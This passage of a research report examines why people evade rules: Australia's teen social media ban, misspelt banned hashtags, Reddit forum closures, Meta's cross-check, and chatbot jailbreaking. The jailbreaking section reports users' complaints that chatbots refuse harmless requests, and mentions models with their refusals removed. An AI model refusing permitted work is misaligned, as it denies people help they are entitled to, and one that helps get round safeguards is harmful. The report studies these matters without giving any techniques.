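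The size of the fall is less certain, because the sample changed. Only 423 of the 792 respondents in June had also taken part in April. Use among 14- and 15-year-olds rose from 64% to 92%, above April's benchmark for older teenagers. For the same formula to give a compliance rate of 5 or 6%, the benchmark must have risen from 87% to about 97 or 98%. That means older teenagers also reported much more use in June, which the ban cannot explain. The new sample may have contained keener users. But compliance also fell sharply among 93 teenagers whom the researchers compared in both surveys, and a change of sample cannot explain that. The decline was therefore probably real, but 93 is a small number, and Pureprofile's survey, published in early June, found 78% of under-16s still using the platforms, not 92%.

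It is unclear whether peers caused the decline. In April, 86% of teenagers who thought all five of their closest friends used a restricted platform had used one themselves, compared with 15% of those who thought none did. Teenagers may copy their friends, as people copied rule-breakers in the red-light experiments, but they also choose friends with similar habits. Returning to the platforms may also have become easier as workarounds spread.

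The same caution applies to the findings on popularity. In April, 44% of respondents said that teenagers who comply are less popular, and 5% said more popular. Current users had about twice as many Instagram followers as non-users, but someone who had left Instagram, or never cared for it, would have fewer followers regardless of how popular they were.

The social environment also changed. In the eSafety panel, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The panel included children as young as ten, and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported feeling less pressure to allow what other parents allow. A ban may therefore be more likely to work with children who haven't yet joined social media than with 15-year-olds who have to give it up.

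### A failed ban or one that barely started?

Critics can point out that most teenagers kept using social media, but supporters can reply that the ban hasn't had a fair test if platforms don't apply it. The figures on children whom platforms never asked their age support that reply, at least for the first few months. According to EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media*, the ban affected 4.7 million accounts soon after it began, but only another 310,000 by March.

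The ban might not work even if platforms applied it. Pureprofile found that one in three under-16s had had a face scan and that half of those passed as over 16, so about one in six under-16s failed a scan. If all of them had then stopped using the platforms, use should have fallen by up to 17 percentage points, but in Pureprofile's surveys it fell by six. The two surveys may have reached different people, and some of those who failed may have kept watching without an account. Still, most of those who failed seem to have kept using social media. A better test would follow children whose accounts the platforms had removed and record how many were back a month later and how they got back on.

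The government has responded by increasing pressure on the companies. On 27 June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum fine for systematic failures to A$99 million (Irish Sun, *Australia toughens enforcement of youth social media ban*). It also proposed letting the regulator compel companies to show what they had done to keep under-16s out (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*). The second measure may matter more, because a larger fine deters little if companies don't expect to pay it, and evidence of what they did or failed to do would make them more likely to pay.

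By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early November, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) still gave the maximum fine as A$49.5 million.

On 3 November the High Court began a two-day hearing of challenges to the ban by Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. The group argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The government defended the ban as a "modest" step, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

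The regulator's next results should help settle whether platforms have become stricter. It planned a six-month survey for June and July 2026, a 12-month survey for November and December, and a final one in late 2027.

### Do teenagers reject the ban or just ignore it?

Someone who keeps an account because the platform never asked their age may still respect the ban. The earlier decision rule described a similar person, who disobeyed only when doing so took no effort and nobody checked.

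Most teenagers seem to understand that they personally risk very little. In the April version of *Why Bans Fail*, 22% of 14- and 15-year-olds said they knew of consequences for under-16s caught using the platforms. In the later brief, the figure is about one in ten. Even these teenagers may have been thinking of losing an account, which is a real consequence but not a legal penalty.

Young people in the focus groups clearly expressed all three kinds of doubt about a rule's sincerity. Teenagers saw weak enforcement at first hand. Some thought the ban was pointless because it left out apps such as Discord, and one 14-year-old dismissed it as politicians priding themselves on being first. A 12-year-old said of the platforms, "They just do the bare minimum to make it sound like they're trying." This is an unusual charge of hypocrisy because it is aimed at the companies that apply the rule. Nobody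 in the published excerpts complains that favoured teenagers are exempt.

But two girls in the same groups had decided not to try to pass an age check. One wasn't sure her parents would allow it. The other thought she wouldn't look old enough, and added that the rules were there for a reason. Several participants expected the ban to benefit younger children who had never had an account. Nansen and colleagues conclude that the children were mostly being practical, not protesting. The researchers recruited 15 volunteers through school newsletters, so the study can't show how common each attitude is.

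Larger surveys come close to the question without answering it. Among teenagers still using the platforms in April, 42% said their friends were there and 27% feared missing out. The list of possible reasons also included "I do not think the ban should apply to me", but the paper reports no figure for it. Christopher Roth, one of the researchers, says that those who quit did so because they expected others to, and not because they found the law convincing. The survey supports the first half of that better than the second, since it never asked directly whether they found it convincing. It did find that 72% of under-16s would prefer an app that limits their use to a ban. A person can prefer a milder rule and still accept the government's right to make a stricter one. (Bursztyn founded a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it, though the company had no role in the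 research.)

Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media* reports that most young Australians already planned to keep using social media before the ban began. This suggests that weak enforcement does not fully explain non-compliance, since they had not yet seen any platform fail to check ages under the ban. But they had grown up with sites that asked only for a birth date, and may have guessed that the new checks would be weak too.

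The eSafety panel is best placed to answer the question. So far it has asked only parents whether they support the ban, and about two-thirds do, but it plans to ask children in later waves. It would be most useful to compare supporters and opponents of the ban among children whose accounts the platforms had removed. If the supporters stayed away and the opponents came back, legitimacy would matter. If both came back at the same rate, the government would gain little from persuading teenagers that the ban is right, and more from making it harder for them to return.

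## Social media content rules: banned hashtags, removed posts and exempt users

In April 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, including #thinspo, short for "thinspiration". A hashtag is a label that lets strangers find a post. Searches for a blocked tag showed no results, but people got around the ban by changing a letter in the tag, which took about as little effort as giving a false date of birth.

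### Misspelt hashtags

For a 2016 paper, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech gathered about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. They identified 672 variations on 17 tags that Instagram had restricted, such as #thyghgapp for #thighgap. The variations became more complex over time. Groups that used altered tags showed 15 to 30% higher participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts dealt more often with self-harm, isolation and suicide.

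Georgia Tech claimed in the headline of its press release about the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), that such bans make things worse. The data don't establish that. People who learn a new spelling to keep posting are probably the most committed members, and their posts might have been just as severe under the old tags. Anyone who searched for a banned tag, found nothing and lost interest would not appear in the data.

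A comparison with Twitter provides better evidence that the ban caused the misspellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, compared the Instagram posts with 4,043 tweets from a similar period, when Twitter did not restrict these tags. Altered tags appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets. The Instagram figure may be too high because the researchers could not search for many of the banned tags directly, so they were more likely to miss posts that used only the original spelling. But altered tags also became 13 percentage points more common on Instagram after the ban, with no significant change on Twitter.

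The evidence that users invented increasingly complex spellings is weaker. Stewart and colleagues counted the characters that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn the original tag into the new one. Tags with one change appeared in 41.1% of posts, those with two in 2.1%, three in 9.6% and four in 10.4%. If people had gradually moved further from the original spelling, we might expect more tags with two changes than with four. The most common tags with three and four changes were versions of a single coded phrase ending in "123", so much of the apparent growth in complexity may reflect that phrase's popularity.

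People were most likely to use altered tags in their first weeks of posting about eating disorders, and later gradually moved back towards ordinary spelling. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some of these newcomers were old members who had opened new accounts after Instagram banned them. Established members may also have needed hashtags less because they already had followers.

Many people in these communities barely used hashtags. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, found accounts through usernames, profile descriptions and Tumblr's own recommendations, and examined 2,612 of their posts. Only 779, or 30%, had any hashtags. That share may be unusually low, since these users had other ways of showing what their accounts were about, but a hashtag ban would not affect the other 70%. Gerrard suggests that companies moderate hashtags partly because hashtags are so visible, so moderating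 them lets a company show its critics that it takes the problem seriously.

Chancellor proposed letting people search for the tags but showing them links to sources of help. Tumblr already did something similar, and it could look just as performative as a ban. When Gerrard chose to follow the topic of bulimia, Tumblr displayed a message offering support, with another automated message below it: "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard." Tumblr then emailed Gerrard more posts on the subject.

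Stricter moderation may still do some good. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, compared discussions of eating disorders on three platforms. Posts that glorified anorexia flourished on Twitter, which moderated them lightly, while discussion on Reddit and TikTok was more concerned with recovery. Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders, and TikTok redirected some searches to mental health resources. However, the platforms attract different people, and Lerman and colleagues searched TikTok with the same keywords as Twitter, so they could easily have missed TikTok posts written in code, which may have been the worst ones. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of banned terms and new spellings, and notes that users also signal to each other through images and sounds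 that a text filter cannot detect.

### Coded words from people who break no rule

On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", often in videos that the platform's rules allow. This coded vocabulary is called algospeak. A sex educator who uses it may accept a ban on pornography but doubt that an automated filter can distinguish pornography from a lesson on contraception.

For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), Ungless, Markl and Ross surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said the platform had removed something they posted, and about 14% said it had suppressed something by leaving it up but showing it to few people. On average, respondents thought TikTok censored at least some posts about politics, sex education, social justice and minority experiences, even though they either did not think its published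 rules banned these topics or were unsure.

Those beliefs did not closely match personal experience. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think TikTok censored posts about social justice, but they did not report significantly more removal or suppression of such posts. They may have heard about the censorship from other users. People can also misjudge their own posts. Six straight respondents said TikTok had removed potentially offensive content from their accounts, but did not report ever posting any.

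Suppression is especially hard to verify, since a video may get few views because it is dull. After TikTok transferred majority ownership of its American business to US investors in January 2026, many users complained that it was suppressing political videos. TikTok also had an outage on 25 January. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* could not rule out that the new owners had changed the recommendation system.

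Users have some reason to expect arbitrary removals, at least on Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content in 24 Reddit forums. Moderators contradicted each other in 13.5% of these decisions, and almost half of those cases involved a bot. Typically, the bot removed a comment and a human moderator restored it. The forums were mostly political or controversial and had volunteered to publish their records, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

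The linguist Kendra Calhoun told the University of Illinois that people from all backgrounds censor their own language on TikTok, but that those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. No public statistics show whether TikTok removes more of their posts. Few people seem to leave TikTok over moderation. About 3% of respondents in the British survey had stopped using it, and only one of them gave excessive moderation as a reason.

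Coded words are therefore a poor measure of contempt for the rules. Many people who use them to get past the filter are posting things a competent human moderator would allow. Their caution also makes moderation harder, because once ordinary users disguise the same words that rule-breakers do, moderators can no longer infer much about a post from a disguised word.

The habit of disguising words can spread even if no rule bans them. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied captions on Chinese videos and argues that altering words both evades moderation and reinforces restrictive norms. A viewer who sees a disguised word may infer that it is forbidden and start disguising it too. Zhao attributes the practice partly to users' distrust of the platform. Creators whose videos contained advertisements altered fewer words overall, but more on a few topics covered by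 explicit warnings. With money at stake, they may have paid closer attention to which rules were real.

### Do explanations and visible rules reduce violations?

If people evade moderation because it seems arbitrary, explaining it might persuade them to follow the rules. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2019 by surveying 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, while 37% did not understand why it happened and 29% expressed frustration. People who had read the forum's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

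In another 2019 paper, Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having a later post removed. The statistical model implied that explaining every removal would cut those odds by about a fifth. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so the information may have helped users more than the feeling that someone had taken their case seriously.

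Neither study shows that explanations caused the improvement. Moderators chose who got an explanation, and they may have favored people who seemed to have made an honest mistake. Those people would probably have broken fewer rules later anyway.

In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers, would display the forum's rules at the top. Displaying the rules made newcomers' comments more than eight percentage points more likely to comply and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

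This is good causal evidence that displaying rules can improve compliance, but it doesn't show that newcomers came to see the rules as more legitimate. Some may not have known the rules before, and others may have taken the notice as a sign that moderators were watching. The notice also affected who chose to participate. Above all, r/science enforced its rules whether or not it displayed them. A site that posts the same notice but ignores violations might get a much smaller benefit, or none once users realize the rules aren't enforced.

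Tyler and colleagues tested the theory of procedural justice on Facebook in a 2021 paper. They asked people whose posts Facebook had removed how fair the process was, then used the company's records to see who broke the rules again. People who thought the process was fairer were less likely to reoffend. The records make this stronger evidence than Tyler's Chicago interviews. But it is a correlation, and people who plan to keep posting the same material may call its removal unfair as an excuse.

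The causal evidence is better for deletion itself. Facebook's automated system gives each comment a score and acts on those above a threshold. In a 2023 paper covering 412 million comments, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West compared comments just above the threshold with similar comments just below it. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in discussions of 20 or fewer comments, including by other participants. People whose comments Facebook deleted also commented less for a while, but the drop in their rule-breaking lasted longer. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no significant effect.

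### Cross-check and the users Meta spared

Under Meta's cross-check programme, posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users received extra review before Facebook or Instagram could remove them. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used leaked documents to reveal that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, some of whom were immune from ordinary enforcement. An internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible".

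There is a reasonable case for some extra review. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions. Even a small error rate would mean removing many legitimate posts, and a mistake about a journalist or an election candidate can do more damage than most.

The Board nevertheless concluded in December 2022 that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to advance human rights, the aim Meta had claimed for it. Decisions about posts by users on the cross-check lists took more than five days on average, and the posts usually stayed up in the meantime. Because most posts get much of their attention early, a five-day delay can have nearly the same effect as an exemption. Meta also lacked adequate data on whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate.

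As well as delaying enforcement, Meta gave one user a lighter penalty. In 2019 a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but it removed only the images. The Board recommended 32 reforms, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 at least in part.

No published study appears to link knowledge of cross-check to rule-breaking by ordinary users. The studies of corrupt mayors and tax-evading celebrities make such an effect plausible, but cross-check is closer to strict hypocrisy, because it let some people break rules that other users had to follow. Comparing violations before and after the leak would not settle the question, because the same leak produced several other damaging stories about the company and Meta keeps changing how it detects violations.

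Some users perceive a double standard. One person told Ungless and colleagues that TikTok's moderators "ban innocent people all the time but keep people who break it". The complaint could equally be about favouritism or incompetence. An experiment could separate the effects of these two beliefs by telling some participants that a platform spares celebrities and others that it makes random mistakes, then observing how both groups behave in a moderated discussion.

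### Closing whole forums

Volunteers run Reddit's forums, but the company occasionally closes one. A closed forum's members usually keep their accounts, so researchers can see how they behave afterwards. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums, including one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many of the members left Reddit, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech.

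In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out that this comparison included comments in the closed forums. Part of the drop was therefore automatic, because nobody could post slurs in those forums after they closed. Their own study examined a larger ban in June 2020, when Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums at once. It counted only comments made elsewhere on Reddit.

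Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified 112 of the larger banned forums and about 189,000 people who had commented in them earlier that year. They compared these people with other Reddit users before and after the ban, using almost all public comments from 2020. The ban reduced the number of slurs in the affected users' comments by about 20%. Most of the reduction remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussion, so it did not happen mainly because users moved to politer forums. Users of similar forums that Reddit had left open showed no such change.

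The most active members did not leave Reddit in large numbers. They wrote more comments on the rest of the site, by 5% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). They also tried new forums in the first few weeks, but there was no sign that they had rebuilt the old ones. Members of the closed forums replied to each other more often for only about a week, probably to discuss the ban.

It is less clear that people became less hateful. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted words from a list of slurs and their common alternative spellings, which would miss newer code words. They argue that users would have struggled to agree on a new vocabulary after a sudden ban. But slurs declined over about ten weeks, which may have been long enough for new code words to spread.

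The cause is also uncertain. Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that people were afraid of punishment, because Reddit had closed forums without banning their members. They think it more likely that people had picked up habits in the closed forums and lost them after leaving. This fits the experiments in which people copied rule-breakers. But if habits were the cause, the heaviest users should have changed most, and people who had spent only a little of their time in the closed forums changed about as much as they did.

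Some bans may also encourage people to leave a movement. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a collection of anti-feminist movements. They used activity in similar forums to estimate what would have happened in that forum if Reddit had not closed r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW in 2021.

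| Change in the recovery forum | After r/Braincels closed | After r/MGTOW closed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | +88% | +65% |
| New participants | +174% | +32% |
| New participants who had used manosphere forums | +95% | +23% |

Russo and colleagues found no accompanying spike in toxic comments, which suggests that angry members had not simply come to cause trouble. But most members of the two closed forums cannot have joined the recovery forum during the months studied, because the data include only 12,720 of its users, compared with more than 170,000 in the closed forums. Posting in the recovery forum is also only a first step towards giving up a belief.

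Quarantining a forum leaves it open but removes it from search results and recommendations, and visitors must click past a warning to enter. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2022 that quarantines cut the number of newcomers to r/TheRedPill by about 80% and to r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, by 58%. Racism and misogyny among existing members did not change. A warning page is enough to turn away people who are mildly curious, but members who already know what is inside click through it.

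A quarantine also gives a community time to prepare a move to another site. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019 and banned it a year later. By then its moderators had set up their own website and moved much of the community there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this move and a similar one by a forum for "incels", men who consider themselves involuntarily celibate. In both cases the new site had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old forum. But the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

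The success of firm enforcement therefore seems to depend largely on how easily people can replace what they have lost. One person can invent a new spelling in seconds and others will understand it, whereas the members of a forum have to agree on a new home and persuade each other to go. The sudden closures of June 2020 made that difficult, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko know of only one of those forums that directly tried to move its community. It went to a close imitation of Reddit, and that site closed in 2025.

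## Why people jailbreak chatbots

Jailbreaking means trying to make a chatbot produce what its developer built it to refuse. The term comes from phone owners who removed manufacturers' limits on their devices. Much chatbot jailbreaking is more ordinary than the hacking this name suggests. Someone whose request is refused can simply ask again, while members of a closed forum have to find another one.

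### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, then analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231 had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. That is 25%, or 28% excluding people who gave no answer.

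These figures show that a minority of people had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, but most of the others had never had a reason to. Only 351 people remembered a chatbot refusing them anything, and about two-thirds of those had tried to get the answer anyway.

The definition was deliberately broad. It would cover both someone who wanted help with a crime and someone who reworded a harmless request that the chatbot had misunderstood. Some of the refusals may not have come from a safeguard, since 47 people said they noticed the refusal because the chatbot gave an error. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

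People in the survey could choose more than one of three motives. The three were about equally common: exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting particular information (120).

These answers don't show what people thought of the rules, because Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether the refusal was fair or whether the company had a right to impose it. Someone who wanted information might have respected the rule, despised it or never thought about it. People could also write in their own reason. One complained of a mistake rather than the rule itself, writing that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Hardly anyone wrote in an objection to the rule, but that means little because people tend to tick the options in front of them.

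Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking a chatbot (32% against 16%), and people who felt confident with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it. Age made no clear difference. When Grosse and Ebert combined these characteristics in one statistical model, none of them reliably predicted jailbreaking, which is surprising given the large gap between men and women.

No one seems to have put the same question to a representative sample since. Chat logs provide a different measure. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations, some from the general public and some from hacking events. Software rated the user's messages as toxic in about 5% of them, and the researchers counted those conversations as jailbreak attempts. This method could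 count a user who swears at a chatbot over a recipe and miss one who politely asks for help with fraud.

The 5% is consistent with the survey because it is a share of conversations, not people. Someone who has tried once in a hundred chats would be counted in the survey's 25%. Some of the logs also date from 2023, so they are not really newer evidence.

### Play, curiosity and an audience

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 dedicated jailbreakers, held in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Most said they did it for fun. Many were curious about what the models could do, and one described spending an hour or two on a question they had not meant to explore. Others were worried about the technology and wanted the public to see that AI companies did not have it under control. Some tested models for a living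 or hoped to. Many also mentioned the recognition that came from posting a good example online.

The researchers found the 28 interviewees by approaching people who had discussed or demonstrated jailbreaks online, then asking each one to suggest others. This method tends to find people who know each other and enjoy an audience. It would probably miss someone who quietly wanted pornography or help with a scam, and none of the interviewees seemed interested in breaking the law. At least 24 were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to an interview. Eight interviewees had doctorates, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. One interviewee joined the researchers to help analyse the interviews.

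Some people jailbreak chatbots as a hobby. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website where visitors voted on each other's jailbreaks. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), he compared success to unlocking the next level of a video game. In South Korea, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) collected 609 prompts for *RICoTA* from conversations that users had chosen to post on a forum after testing a social chatbot or playing games with it.

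People don't usually advertise behaviour they expect others to condemn, yet some jailbreakers publish their jailbreaks. In Bicchieri's terms, their communities lack the second belief that sustains a norm, that other people think one ought to obey it. Only one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed reported being criticised for publishing jailbreaks, and that was in a single comment.

OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it might warn, suspend or ban those who kept asking for forbidden material. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A hobbyist could reasonably conclude that OpenAI wanted people to test the rule, which is different from concluding that the rule was for show.

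### What people complain about on forums

Objections to the rules are more likely to appear in forum posts, where people explain themselves without a researcher's list of options. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Members criticised the "paternalistic" safety filters of commercial chatbots and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own standards, for example so they could write horror stories or erotic role-play.

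Some members of a forum about alternatives to commercial chatbots thought that restricting open models was pointless, because there would be bad actors with or without them. Critics of regulation also saw safety as a pretext for centralising control of AI. Both groups were clearly accusing restrictions of failing to serve their stated aim. But members also ran their own models to protect their privacy, save money and stop a company's updates from breaking their work. Because they had chosen to join such a forum, their views are probably more hostile than most users'.

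People who use chatbots as companions often complain about inconsistency. *Technically Love*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a user who could role-play sex with a chatbot one month but could not kiss its neck the next. Others blamed new filters when a chatbot's replies became shorter or shallower, though users often cannot tell a new filter from a change in the model. Several said they could not reach anyone at the company, a problem that *Technically Love* found especially common among Replika users. Tyler lists consistent rules and a chance to be heard among the things people want from an authority. Not everyone wanted looser rules, though, and in a smaller group of posts, users worried about children seeing explicit material.

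Campaigners trying to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn from ChatGPT, made similar complaints. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted their arguments into categories. One covered unwanted interventions, including censorship, excessive safety, unnecessary warnings and paternalistic responses. Another covered demands for choice and consent when a company changes or removes a model.

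In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked chatbot users in late 2025 to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Censorship came second, with 26 of 170 answers, behind invented facts, with 38. The examples were refusals of legitimate requests and blocks on creative writing, so these users seem to have objected mainly to over-refusal. Most respondents came from technology forums and professional networks, and the general public may care less.

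### Four explanations

These studies suggest four explanations for jailbreaking. People may object to the rules, react against being refused, enjoy the challenge and the praise, or still need an answer after a chatbot refuses a harmless request. Each explanation predicts a different result if developers change how chatbots refuse.

| Explanation | If refusals became fewer | If refusals were better explained |
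|---|---|---|
| Objection to the rules | Less jailbreaking, if developers drop the rules people object to | Less, among people who accept the reasons |
| Reactance | Less, because fewer people feel a loss of freedom | Little change, or more if the reasons sound like a lecture |
| Play and status | Little change while some refusals remain | Little change |
| Ordinary need | Less, roughly in line with the fall in mistaken refusals | Less, if the explanation shows what the chatbot can do instead |

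Students' chat logs show ordinary needs behind some workarounds. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why the applicant was qualified. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked for advice on answering the question, got an outline, and later got a sample answer. That student might count as a jailbreaker under Grosse and Ebert's definition. Another student insulted ChatGPT when it could not see two pages of a colouring book, and left.

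But a large share of jailbreaking would probably continue even if chatbots never refused a request by mistake. In the British survey, 111 of the 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal did not say they wanted particular information. Some of the 120 who did must have wanted things that a chatbot should refuse.

Much of the remaining jailbreaking is play, which reverses part of the earlier decision rule. The effort of getting past a safeguard normally discourages people from trying, but for someone who enjoys puzzles it is part of the appeal. A stronger safeguard could therefore attract more attempts, at least until people gave up, while still reducing the number that succeed.

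Most of the evidence for reactance shows only that people were annoyed. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers used chatbots to encourage people who had posted toxic comments to be more civil, and several disliked being told what to do by a bot. A user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) compared the withdrawal of GPT-4o to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. Both reactions fit the theory, but they came from people who were arguing with a bot or protesting against a company rather than jailbreaking.

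Chat logs offer only weak evidence on whether firmer refusals provoke people. In one large set of conversations, chatbots gave fewer toxic answers in June 2023, probably because the models were updated, while users' toxicity stayed about the same. If the change had caused strong reactance, users' toxicity should have risen. But toxicity is a crude measure, and some people may have become angrier while others gave up, leaving the overall level unchanged.

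People often say they object to chatbots' rules, but there is much less evidence from their behavior that this is why they jailbreak. Someone who calls a filter paternalistic may keep using the chatbot within its limits or may have switched to another one. Explaining refusals might win some of these people over, but in an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Those refusals were for lack of information rather than policy, and the researchers did not measure whether people tried to get around them. Offering part of an answer may help more, since *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers.

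A company could test these explanations by randomly giving some users a chatbot that refuses fewer harmless requests, while keeping the strictest safeguards the same for everyone. If over-refusal leads people to jailbreak only because they need harmless answers, those users should make fewer jailbreak attempts for harmless answers and just as many for dangerous ones. If over-refusal also makes people lose respect for the rules, both kinds of attempt should fall.

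### Reddit removes r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit removed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. In a notice, Reddit said only that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of the site. One observer said the forum had received no warning. Some people speculated, though no evidence has emerged, that the forum's prompts might have threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI.

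The notice gave members little reason to think the decision fair, since it named a rule without saying what they had done to break it. X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, were more explicit. They banned jailbreaking intended to override safety controls, and people who broke the terms could lose their accounts.

Much less is known about where the Reddit members went. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling servers on Discord, a group chat service, and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no numbers. The 229,000 members were not all active jailbreakers, because anyone can join a forum just to read it.

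Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that members of the hateful forums Reddit closed in June 2020 later used fewer slurs elsewhere on the site. Jailbreakers who lost a forum had less to rebuild, because their community was already spread across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack when Inie and colleagues conducted their interviews. Losing a large audience might still discourage people who jailbreak for applause, but it would make little difference to someone who rewords a harmless question after a refusal and has never heard of the forum.

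### Leaving for models without safeguards

People who dislike a chatbot's refusals can also switch to another chatbot. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of users had used at least two in the previous six months. The 26 people who rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, scored its content policy higher than any other reason for choosing it. The group is tiny, but it shows that some people see looser rules as a reason to switch.

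A more drastic form of substitution is to use an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so other people can run it on their own computers and alter it. Some people remove the model's tendency to refuse and share the altered version, which users don't need to jailbreak.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That average doesn't show how many people use them, since a few popular models can raise it and one person can download a model many times. Many of the models are also copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers.

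Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models. According to 10a Labs, new applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began when the models became easier to install, several months before a new tool caused a surge in the number of models. In the r/LocalLLaMA discussions, members complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable than commercial ones. These drawbacks probably kept many people using commercial chatbots whose rules they disliked.

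10a Labs used an AI model to sort the 1,643 applications it found. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking and fraud. The rest could have harmless or harmful uses, and general chatbots were the most common type overall. The 25% is approximate because nobody checked the model's accuracy against human judgements.

It is not known how many users of these models left a commercial chatbot because of its refusals, and how many came for privacy, low cost or curiosity. This matters because a company that tightens its safeguards and then sees fewer jailbreak attempts cannot tell from its own logs whether people have given up or moved to a model that never refuses.

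## AI companies that changed or did not enforce their own rules

Users of a commercial chatbot may see its rules change within weeks. The company may be revising a rule for the reason it gives, or waiving it to make money. Other rules stay in the published policy, but the company doesn't enforce them. Users see the result but not the motive, so they can mistake an honest revision for a sham. A company that gives up revenue by changing a rule probably means what it says, though it may also be trying to avoid a lawsuit. Its stated reason is also more credible if it did the other things that reason would require.

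### Replika removes a feature it had sold

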